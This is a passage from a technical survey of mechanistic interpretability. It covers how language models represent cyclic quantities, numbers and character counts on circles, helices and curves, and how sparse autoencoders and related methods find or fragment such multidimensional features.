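*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument beyond cycles to any group of operations that rearranges a set of words without changing how often they occur together. It proves that the coordinates of the word vectors are then entries of the matrices in the group's irreps. The symmetry determines which irreps are possible, and the strength of each one depends on the text.

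The first check repeated the analysis of the months on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The interval between two months predicted their association (R² = 0.87). Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the circle at frequency 1, where the ideal is 30°, and 66° apart in the circle at frequency 2, where the ideal is 60°.

In music, the 24 major and minor chords are related by operations that don't commute. Transposition moves a chord up or down by a number of semitones, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Storan and colleagues counted how often each pair of chords occurs close together in 371 Bach chorales. The full table has 300 independent entries. Averaging the entries that would be equal under exact symmetry leaves 19 distinct numbers, which account for 82 per cent of the variation.

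The theory predicts that the major chords lie on one circle and the minor chords on another of the same size in the same plane, rotated by some angle. The chord vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The strongest plane has frequency 5, so each semitone is a turn of 150°. A musical fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, forming the circle of fifths from music theory. The activations of a small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91.

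The chords also show that word statistics do not always favour frequency 1. Months that are close in the calendar tend to occur together, which favours low frequencies and so predicts calendar order. Other cycles can have other orders, since chords that occur together in Bach are often a fifth apart, which favours frequency 5.

In a third case, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed their data and found that in five of seven models, the representations also contain patterns that vary faster across the sphere. These patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of the higher-frequency circles for months. The theory predicts them if the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky.

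The evidence linking this structure to text is weaker here. The researchers looked for the same structure in 24 old astronomy books and used the four in which co-occurrence was significantly related to position in the sky. Selecting books this way makes a match less surprising. The resulting vectors agreed with true positions at an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. In simulations, matching the model's score took 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. A large model may well have been trained on that much, but the researchers' theorems apply to word vectors, and extending them to a language model's activations is an assumption.

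### Two explanations for one shape

The theory of word statistics and the theory of computation predict the same shapes. Small networks trained on group operations develop circles and other codes built from irreps. Word vectors for months and chords do too, even though the procedure that produces them never composes two operations. A language model may therefore contain a circle, or even a higher-dimensional irrep, without performing the corresponding operation.

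The evidence favours word statistics over arithmetic as the explanation for the calendar circle. Word statistics explain why the circle runs in calendar order and why GPT-2 has one. Models also have far more text from which to learn these statistics, because months and seasonal words are much more common than calendar sums. The calendar therefore gives little support to the prediction that models will represent a concept on a circle because they must do arithmetic with it, since the circle would have been there anyway.

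Computation is still part of this explanation, because predicting nearby words is itself a task. Two seasonal coordinates are an efficient way to make these predictions for thousands of words at once, and word counts can show in advance how the predictions should vary over the year.

Word statistics explain less about quantities that the text never mentions. For "six months after August", the model has to compute 14 (August is month 8, plus 6), which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model's circles of period 2, 5 and 10 serve a computation in a way that the calendar circle apparently does not. But the model could have reused those periods from its representations of written numbers, which text statistics may also shape.

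An experiment with an invented calendar could separate the two explanations. Researchers could make up twelve month names and train a language model on text in which every pair of names occurs together equally often and every other word occurs equally often with each name. Some of the text would state sums, such as "three months after [one name] is [another]", with every starting month and every number of months equally common. If the model still represented the names on a circle, the need to add would be the likely cause, and the circle would be as likely to have frequency 5 as frequency 1.

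## Numbers and character counts in language models

Language models place numbers on circles as well as on a straight line, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and a network can do it with the line alone. They also place character counts on a curve, although a count only rises until the line of text ends. Researchers have claimed that the models compute with these curves. Finding a curve doesn't establish this, because a curve can be present without affecting the output, and it can affect the output without any part of the model moving states along it.

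### A helix for numbers

Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relied on Fourier features of the numbers, and they found preliminary evidence of such features in larger models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a shape for these representations and a way models add with them. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

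The shape came from GPT-J's states just after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the states repeat at each period, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The states' strongest direction of variation also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the state for the number *a* as

$$h(a) = C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right)^{\top}$$

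with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, which they fitted by regression, sets the direction and size of each part. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, so they called the whole arrangement a generalized helix. It has nine coordinates on paper and eight in practice, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number.

The choice of periods involved some judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, and the peak at period 2 disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. But the fit also predicts states that were not used to make it. They fitted a helix of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3 and projected the numbers that do into the same space. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

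Some parts of the helix would be separable on their own. If the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, whether a number is odd gives no information about its remainder after division by 5, so the period-2 coordinate is independent of the period-5 circle. The period-10 circle depends on both, because a number's last digit determines both its parity and that remainder.

### Replacing a number with a formula

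To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum such as 20 + 5, replaced its state at the 20 with the state the formula gives for 63, and measured how much its score for the answer 68 rose. The table gives the average rise at the layer where each replacement worked best.

| What replaced the state | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The real state for the new number | 8.34 |
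| The full helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine strongest directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the real state. Most of this came from the circles, perhaps because the circle of period 100 already indicates a number's size, so the line adds little. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked on the rest, while one fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Deleting the helix's directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole state.

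These results are good evidence that later layers read the number from the helix when they add. But the helix doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about numbers. It did worse than the nine strongest directions on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0.

### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models then add with the clock algorithm, rotating each circle for *a* by the angle for *b*. They traced the steps in GPT-J, where attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

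Strong evidence suggests that GPT-J represents sums as a helix. At some layers, replacing the final state with a nine-coordinate helix for *a* + *b* worked better than keeping its 27 strongest directions. GPT-J could still complete 80 per cent of the prompts when all but about 1 per cent of the neurons were held at their averages. The inputs to the other 1 per cent rise and fall periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

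The clock algorithm needs products such as cos α cos β to perform rotation, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate them. Their helix for the sum is consistent with both the clock and pizza algorithms, because in small networks the pizza algorithm also ends with a separate angle for each sum. Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that multiply periodic functions of the two inputs. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for the sum worked least well in Llama, and they suspect that the model uses additional methods.

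Noise may explain why a model would use circles for addition when a line could also represent the numbers. The best straight line through GPT-J's numbers fits with an R² of 0.997. If the line predicts numbers from 0 to 99 that accurately, the typical error is about 1.6. Adding two numbers with errors of that size gives a sum within half a unit of the right answer only about 18 per cent of the time. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J.

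GPT-J's mistakes also fit a base-10 code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 per cent exactly 10 too high. Numbers that are 10 apart share a point on every circle except the one with the longest period, so they are the hardest to distinguish, as in the margin calculation for a hundred values. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as would be expected if they came from failing to carry.

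### A bag of heuristics

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics, implemented by particular neurons, rather than with a general algorithm. For 36 + 38, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers that end in 4, and another might raise the scores of all answers from 60 to 78 because both numbers are in the thirties. Enough of these heuristics together would pick out 74 without any neuron performing a rotation.

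The heuristic and rotation accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a network has to build a rotation out of neurons, and each neuron can supply only part of it. For example, the period-5 neurons that add hours in Llama-3.1-8B look like heuristics individually, but together they move the state to the correct point on a circle.

The main disagreement is whether the pieces form one operation that works for all inputs. The periodic fits for GPT-J suggest that many of them do, but those fits don't account for a quarter of the performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the important neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B have patterns unlike any in GPT-J. They also accept that a model may use the clock alongside other methods. The evidence for periodic computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a single algorithm.

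Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, 2026) examined a wider range of quantities in the same three models, including digits, carries and partial products in addition and multiplication. They looked only at the final equals sign and asked whether a probe can decode each quantity, what shape it forms, whether that shape belongs to the quantity or comes from a related one, and whether the output depends on the quantity. Where one shape clearly fit best, it was either a helix of changing radius or a torus, which broadly agrees with the earlier work.

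Kumar and colleagues tested where a shape came from by deleting the directions of related quantities. They classed the shape as inherited if the evidence for it did not grow afterwards, which was the result in 81 per cent of 1,330 cases. Each case was a combination of quantity, task, model, layer and way of preparing the data. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

The figure of 46 understates how often shapes matter to the output, because intervening on inherited shapes changed the output about as often as intervening on the others. Some inheritance is unavoidable. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7, so its shape should be inherited from that product. The result mainly shows that labels may be wrong, since a circle that seems to represent one quantity may belong to another. The interventions changed all of a shape's directions at once and did not move states along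 the shape, so they don't test for rotation.

### Peaks without readable digits

A Fourier peak is even weaker evidence than a shape. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied number embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each number before its first layer. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers, recurrent language models and simple word vectors. Even a list of how often each number occurs in text has these peaks, probably because round numbers are common.

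Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100, probes on a transformer scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. Probes on Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes did no better than guessing.

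The explanation lies in what a peak measures. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total strength at period *T* and its harmonics, the periods *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on. For *N* numbers, Fu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average code of the numbers with remainder *r* and $\mu$ is the average of all the codes. A peak therefore means that the averages lie apart. It gives no information about how widely the individual numbers scatter around them.

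Suppose the code for each number from 0 to 99 is the number plus twice its last digit. The last-digit term repeats every 10 numbers, so the code's Fourier spectrum has a clear peak at period 10. Numbers ending in 0 have codes 0, 10, ..., 90, and numbers ending in 5 have codes 15, 25, ..., 105. The average codes for neighbouring digits are only 3 apart, but the codes for each digit span a range of 90, so the line cannot be cut into ten segments, one for each last digit.

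Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can fail to recover the remainder however strong the peak at period *T* is. The probe needs some strength at that period, but it also needs directions in which the averages for different remainders differ by more than the representations of numbers with the same remainder vary. By this measure, the best direction in the LSTM was about a hundred times worse than the best in the transformer.

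The two properties also have different causes. When every number in the training text was replaced with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, the transformer's peaks barely changed but its probe accuracy fell to chance. To develop readable remainders, the transformer needed both the links between numbers and their surrounding text and several numbers in the same passage. The architecture and optimizer also mattered. LSTMs developed readable remainders only with added connections that let information bypass a layer.

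Addition can also produce remainders that appear in the answer. A model that adds 1,742 and 2,581 in chunks of three digits has to end its answer with 323, which is 742 + 581 modulo 1,000. Fu and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on problems like this developed circular representations. When every number fitted into one token, whether they did so depended on the optimizer. The argument for rotations predicts this difference, because only the chunked sums wrap around. Circular representations of numbers in a language model could therefore come from text, arithmetic or both.

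These tests concern embeddings, which later layers can rearrange. In GPT-J, the helix worked much better after the first layer than before it. The warning about peaks also doesn't undermine the findings from Nanda's small networks, because deleting the circular components left those networks unable to solve the task.

### Correct sums without a readable sum

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. The model correctly answered 94 per cent of new sums in that range. They then used linear probes on the model's state at the point where the answer begins, for numbers from 0 to 999. The probes recovered the last digit of the first number in 87.0 per cent of cases, that of the second number in 98.1 per cent, and that of the sum in 12.7 per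 cent, where guessing gives 10 per cent.

Part of this may result from how Llama divides numbers into tokens. About half of these sums are 1,000 or more, and Llama writes those in at least two tokens, so it doesn't need the last digit to produce the first one. The other half fit into one token, so this can't explain the whole result. The model may have represented the last digit in a different layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Barman and colleagues did not intervene on the states, so it is unclear how the model added.

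They also trained a version with extra numerical inputs and training targets, which raised the probe's accuracy on the last digit of the sum to 84.8 per cent. This version got only 27 per cent of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits longer than in training, and almost none when they were three or four digits longer. Making the sum's last digit readable by a probe was therefore not enough to give the model a general method of addition.

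Larger Llama models can behave differently. Feucht and colleagues could easily read the remainders of sums in Llama-3.1-8B, and changing those remainders changed the model's answer. But a model that represents each of two inputs on a circle does not necessarily represent their sum on one.

### Counting towards the end of a line

Character counting is a clearer example of a model using a curve in its computation. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word won't fit. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku put the line breaks in the right places with high probability.

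In one of their prompts, lines are limited to 50 characters and the last line already contains 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku should start a new line. None of these numbers appears in the text, so Haiku has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the remainder with the length of a word it has not yet written.

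The six dimensions of Haiku's count curve don't seem to make the count itself more precise than a straight line would. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the straight-line probe's R² of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about five characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, also has a typical error of five characters.

Haiku builds the curve by adding the outputs of several attention heads. In its first layer, five heads each estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different distances from the break. Each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the rays point in different directions, so their sum curves. These five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding six more, mainly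 from the next layer, raises this to 0.97.

### Lining up two curves

Haiku represents the width of the line on a second curve, which is stored at the line breaks. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves through the inner products that set their attention. The heads' weights first rotate one curve so that a count of *i* lines up with a width slightly greater than *i*. If each curve consisted of circles with frequencies $\omega_f$ and strengths $A_f$, the score would be

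$$s(i,k) = \sum_f A_f\cos\big(\omega_f(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

for count *i*, width *k* and the head's offset ε. It is highest when *k* = *i* + ε. A head with an offset of 8 would therefore respond most strongly to a count of 42 when the width is 50, and to a count of 92 when the width is 100. The same weights work for every width because the rotation depends only on the offset.

Counts and widths on a ray would not produce such a peak. A parabola could, as in the construction for finding a position in a text, so the task doesn't strictly require this curve. But Haiku's curve behaves much as the formula assumes. Circles explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the best possible choice of the same number of dimensions.

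A single boundary head can't distinguish every number of characters remaining, because its response rises and then falls. One head responds most strongly between 5 and 17 characters from the end, and its output is similar at 5 and at 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, typically three in a layer. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but together the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, with a different point for each number of characters remaining.

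Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for this operation in the weights. They trained probes for each count and each width, passed the probe vectors through a head's weights, and measured how well the count and width vectors lined up. In the boundary heads, each count matched a slightly larger width across the whole range. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not have this pattern.

### Where the curves straighten out

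Haiku should break the line if the next word needs more characters than remain, so the final decision needs only a threshold on the difference between these two quantities. At about 90 per cent of the model's depth, the average states for the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. Their sum therefore has a direction that tracks the difference, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

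Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, using only three dimensions. In 91 per cent of comparisons, a place that needed a line break scored higher than one that didn't. Some errors came from the model's prediction of the next word, and the boundary doesn't account for words that take several tokens.

The shape of each representation thus depends on the operation that uses it. The character count, which attention heads have to match against many possible widths, lies on a strongly bent curve. The remaining characters and the word length, which the model only has to compare to find which is greater, lie on much straighter curves. Their smaller range, about 15 characters, may also reduce the need for bending.

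### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count curve in two ways. When they deleted its six dimensions from an early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average state for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. Similar changes to the two-dimensional curve for remaining characters also controlled the line break.

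Researchers could also mislead the model by changing only its input text. In listings of changes to source code, "@@" marks a place from which counting might restart. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew some counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only moderate effects. Strings that diverted more attention tended to change the prediction more.

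These experiments establish more than the work on addition does. Moving the state from one point on the curve to another changes the output as expected, and the weights that compare the two curves are visible. The main limitation is that the experiments cover only one model, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect.

### Reproductions in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), two researchers at T-Tech looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and examined models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Gemma 2 models predicted 71 to 78 per cent of the line breaks correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted at most 20 per cent. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m got 64 per cent right and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20.

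| Model | Best layer | R² of the count probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the models with good probes, the average states for successive counts formed smooth, ordered curves. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 also contained features that respond to limited ranges of counts, as in Haiku. But the probes were less accurate than in Haiku, and the signal was strongest in later layers. Three dimensions also captured nearly all the variance, while in Haiku it took six to capture 95 per cent.

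Using a single line width may account for some of these differences. When every line has room for 150 characters, the number remaining is always 150 minus the count, so the experiment can't distinguish the two quantities. Haiku represents the number remaining on a simpler curve, which appears later than the curve for the count. Some of the curves in the open models may therefore represent the number remaining instead of the count.

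The T-Tech study also included no interventions and did not look for attention heads that line up two curves. It shows that an ordered curve is common, but not that these models use it. Probe strength is only a rough guide to a model's performance. For example, Gemma-3-4B has one of the weakest probes, yet every Gemma 3 model in the study predicted at least 64 per cent of the line breaks.

### Which curves the models use

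The table separates two kinds of evidence. An intervention can show that the output depends on a curve. To show that the model computes along the curve, researchers also have to find the operation that shifts, combines or compares points on it.

| Representation | Output depends on it | Operation along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Input numbers in GPT-J | Yes | Not needed to read a number |
| Sums in GPT-J | Yes | Inferred, but the products are missing |
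| Sums in Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Neurons that multiply periodic inputs |
| Number embeddings in Fu's models | Not tested | Not tested |
| Character counts in Haiku | Yes | Heads that rotate one curve onto another |
| Character counts in open models | Not tested | Not tested |

Haiku's boundary heads are the best evidence that a language model computes on a curve. They make their comparison inside attention, where the model can't first use a nonlinear layer to turn a straight line into a curve, so the theory predicts that a curved representation helps most there. Circles clearly matter for addition, but researchers still dispute how fully the model's method amounts to rotation.

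Even in Haiku, the experiments don't establish that the need to break lines created the curve. Training otherwise identical models on text with and without a fixed line width would test this. If line breaking is the cause, only the models trained on wrapped text should represent character counts along such a curve.

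## Where and how often such features should appear, and what searches have found

Each argument so far predicts the shape of a quantity's representation from what the network does with that quantity, and experiments could contradict these predictions.

| Computation | Expected shape and dimension | Cheaper alternative | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding around a cycle | One or more circles, with two dimensions each | Ordinary addition, then a subtraction or a lookup table | At the words for the values, and in the layers that add them |
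| Composing operations that don't commute | An irrep, with *d* dimensions for a state and *d*² for an operation | Yes-or-no features for where each object goes | In the layers that compose operations, or in a running state at every step |
| Picking out one of many values | A curve that bends through two or more dimensions | A line, which one feed-forward layer unfolds | In the activations that attention heads read to match values |
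| Comparing magnitudes | A line, with one dimension | None | Just before the layer that applies the threshold |
| Tracking uncertainty | Points throughout a simplex, with *k* − 1 dimensions for *k* states | Separate beliefs about parts that are nearly independent | At every position where the state is still uncertain |
| Detecting an unrelated category | One direction | None | At the word itself, and wherever later layers use the category |

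For operations that don't commute, *d* is the dimension of the irreducible representation. For permutations of five objects, *d* can be 4, in which case a permutation takes up 4² = 16 dimensions before the network combines it with another.

Evidence against the table would include representations of 120 unrelated dog breeds that lie close to a single plane, attention heads that match many values of a quantity the model stores on a straight line, or a sharply curved representation of a quantity the model only compares with a threshold. A circle of months in a model that can't add months is not a counterexample, because word statistics can produce the same shape.

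The less demanding alternatives make the table harder to refute, unless we can tell in advance which outcome to expect. For cycles, the expected outcome depends on what else the network has learned. A small network trained only on modular addition should develop circles, whereas a language model can reuse its ordinary addition, as Llama-3.1-8B does for months. A language model that could do ordinary addition but had neurons with a period of 12 for adding months would contradict this expectation.

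### Two meanings of "how often"

Suppose a model has 10,000 features, 50 of which are multidimensional and irreducible. These make up 0.5 per cent of the features, but if one of them encodes the position of each token in the text, at least one is active on 100 per cent of tokens. Any claim about how often such features occur therefore has to specify whether the frequency is a share of features or of tokens.

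Cyclic concepts should be rare, both as a share of all features and in how often they appear in text. Everyday language has only a few, including weekdays, months, hours, compass directions, musical notes and hues. Each adds one feature to the total, or a few if the model uses several circles to represent it, while people, places and species add thousands. Few tokens concern a weekday or a compass direction.

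Models also have few codes for position and number, but they use them far more often. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token, and Adam Yedidia found in 2023 that these vectors form a helix. Engels and colleagues distinguish this helix from the circles they searched for, because it comes from separate parameters and doesn't represent anything in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count has to be available throughout any text with a fixed line width, and a number code is active wherever a number appears.

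Dooms and Gauderis (2025) found in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* that a small number of features can be active much of the time. They trained a new kind of dictionary on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. About 2 per cent of the dictionary's features were active on a large share of inputs, even though training penalized frequent activation. When they made the dictionary order its features by importance, these frequently active features moved to the front. The measurement doesn't show how many of them are multidimensional.

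The frequency of features that represent uncertainty is the hardest to predict. A model can rarely predict with certainty how a text will continue, so beliefs about hidden states could be active on most tokens. There could also be many of these beliefs, since a world made of nearly independent parts calls for a separate small belief about each. But a belief about two possibilities takes only one dimension, and nobody knows how often a language model tracks three or more. So although the theory predicts that cycles make up a small share of features, it doesn't predict the share of irreducible features as a whole.

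### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues searched two language models without choosing concepts in advance. For GPT-2, they took the roughly 25,000 directions of a sparse autoencoder for layer 7 and sorted them into 1,000 groups by the angles between them. They expected one circle to produce many similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the model's activations from that group's directions alone and looked at the result in the planes where it varied most.

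The researchers had first tried the method on artificial data, using points on two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and a dictionary of 64 directions. Grouping the directions recovered both circles almost exactly, although the researchers had set the number of groups to two.

A visual search of about 500 of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 found three clear circles: weekdays, months and years of the 20th century. When all 1,000 groups were scored by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index, weekdays ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th.

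These ranks are compatible with very different numbers of irreducible features. If only the three circles are irreducible, the share is 0.3 per cent of the groups, but it rises to 2.8 per cent if every group that scored at least as high as the months is irreducible. Engels and colleagues also combined the two indices another way, which ranked weekdays 8th, months 105th and years 12th. Counting every group down to the months would then give 10.5 per cent.

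For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the dictionary had 65,536 directions. The researchers linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. This produced about 2,700 groups. Of the roughly 2,000 they inspected, only those for weekdays and months were clearly irreducible. The circles also included related terms, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

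### Why the search found so few

Engels and colleagues offer four possible explanations for finding few multidimensional features. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the grouping may have missed some, or there may not be many to find.

There is a little evidence that researchers missed the meaning of some groups. In two of the high-scoring groups in GPT-2, one for the word "such" and one for the letter "B", the points seemed to be arranged partly by the token that came next. The groups might therefore represent beliefs about the coming text, as the argument from uncertainty predicts.

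The scoring also favours circles over shapes with more dimensions, because it examines one plane at a time. Points spread evenly over a sphere look like a disc from every side, and the disc's two coordinates share only 0.79 bits of information, compared with 1.95 bits for the heptagon of weekdays. With mixture indices of about 0.11 for the sphere and 0.29 for the heptagon, the sphere scores about half as high as the heptagon, even though no rotation splits a sphere into independent parts.

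Grouping can also fail if a dictionary covers a circle with too few directions. With a cosine threshold of 0.5, evenly spaced neighbours stay linked only if they are at most 60 degrees apart, which takes at least six directions. With five, neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, and the method used on Mistral would break the circle into single directions. A component shared by all the directions, as on a cone, would raise the cosines and make grouping easier.

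When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold, low values merged all the directions into one group and high values put each direction in its own group. The weekday group appeared only at intermediate values, though over a fairly wide range of them. A threshold that works for weekdays may not work for a feature with fewer directions or a different shape.

### How autoencoders break up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what happens to a curve or surface when a sparse autoencoder represents it. They distinguish three outcomes, which a circle can illustrate:

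- **Capture:** a small, fixed set of directions spans the circle's plane, and the dictionary uses this set for every point.
- **Shattering:** each direction covers its own arc, and directions for different arcs are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping directions are active at each point, and no small set is enough for the whole circle.

All three can reconstruct the activations accurately. In an artificial test, the researchers mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and varied how many directions the autoencoder could use at once. The shapes shattered when it could use very few directions, capture was best at around four, and larger numbers led to dilution.

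The team then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For known curves and surfaces, such as those for temperature, colour and weekday, reconstruction kept improving as directions were added, well past the number that the shape's dimensions would require. The autoencoders had mostly spread each shape across many features. For calendar years, some features were active for years with the same last digit, and others for years in the same decade. An analyst inspecting these features one at a time would see separate digits and decades rather than a single curve.

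Similarity of direction is therefore a poor way to tell which features belong together. Under capture, the directions that span a plane can be perpendicular. Under shattering, directions on opposite sides of a circle point away from each other. In the heptagon of weekdays, for example, the cosine between Monday and Thursday is −0.90, so similarity links them only through a chain of neighbouring days.

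Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether features belong together, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Neither the cosine between directions nor the correlation between activation strengths separated the three concepts. Measures based on which features are active together did much better. The test was very small, however, and the researchers had used labels to choose the nine features. Grouping features by similar direction can also work, since it found weekdays in both GPT-2 and Mistral, but that doesn't show how many other features it missed.

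### Grouping features by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues look for pairs of features that are active together much more or much less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

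The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature *i* is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features once the others are taken into account. For just two features, it is

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\log\frac{p(\text{both})\;p(\text{neither})}{p(\text{only the first})\;p(\text{only the second})}$$

Suppose two features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens. If they are independent, they are active together on average on about 100 tokens in a million, and *J* is zero. If they are active together on only one token in a million, *J* is about −1.2. Capture tends to produce positive couplings, because its directions are active together, while shattering produces strongly negative ones. Dilution produces both, so the method groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

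On one autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered three groups the researchers already knew about: temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a new group that encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers still describe such recovery as unreliable, because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings.

Strong couplings also don't show that a feature is irreducible. A token that refers to a poodle rarely also refers to a beagle, so a dictionary with one direction per breed would have strongly negative couplings between breeds. The breeds would form a group, as the arcs of a circle do, even though they are only a mixture. Co-activation can suggest which features to examine together, but researchers still have to check the shape those features form.

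### Dictionaries of blocks

Another approach is to change the dictionary so that it doesn't break up shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions. The dictionary limits how many blocks are active, but not how many directions are active within a block. It selects blocks by the length of their contribution, which doesn't change when the axes inside a block rotate. A circle can then occupy one block, with every point on it counting equally toward the sparsity limit.

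*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar change and proves that one block can represent a whole multidimensional feature if it has at least as many dimensions as the feature. It also proves that the best solutions recover the feature's subspace. The improvement comes from removing the penalty on individual coordinates.

On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the block dictionaries of Fel and colleagues recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape's contribution. The best possible result was 99 per cent, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. The data matched the assumptions behind the blocks, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not that real activations satisfy them.

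The researchers then applied blocks to vision models. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has well-known neurons that detect curves at different orientations, and the researchers found that these neurons read from one continuous curve in activation space. In DINOv3, a more recent image model, they used blocks to find surfaces for lighting and shadows. Fel and colleagues report that the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions, and that blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did.

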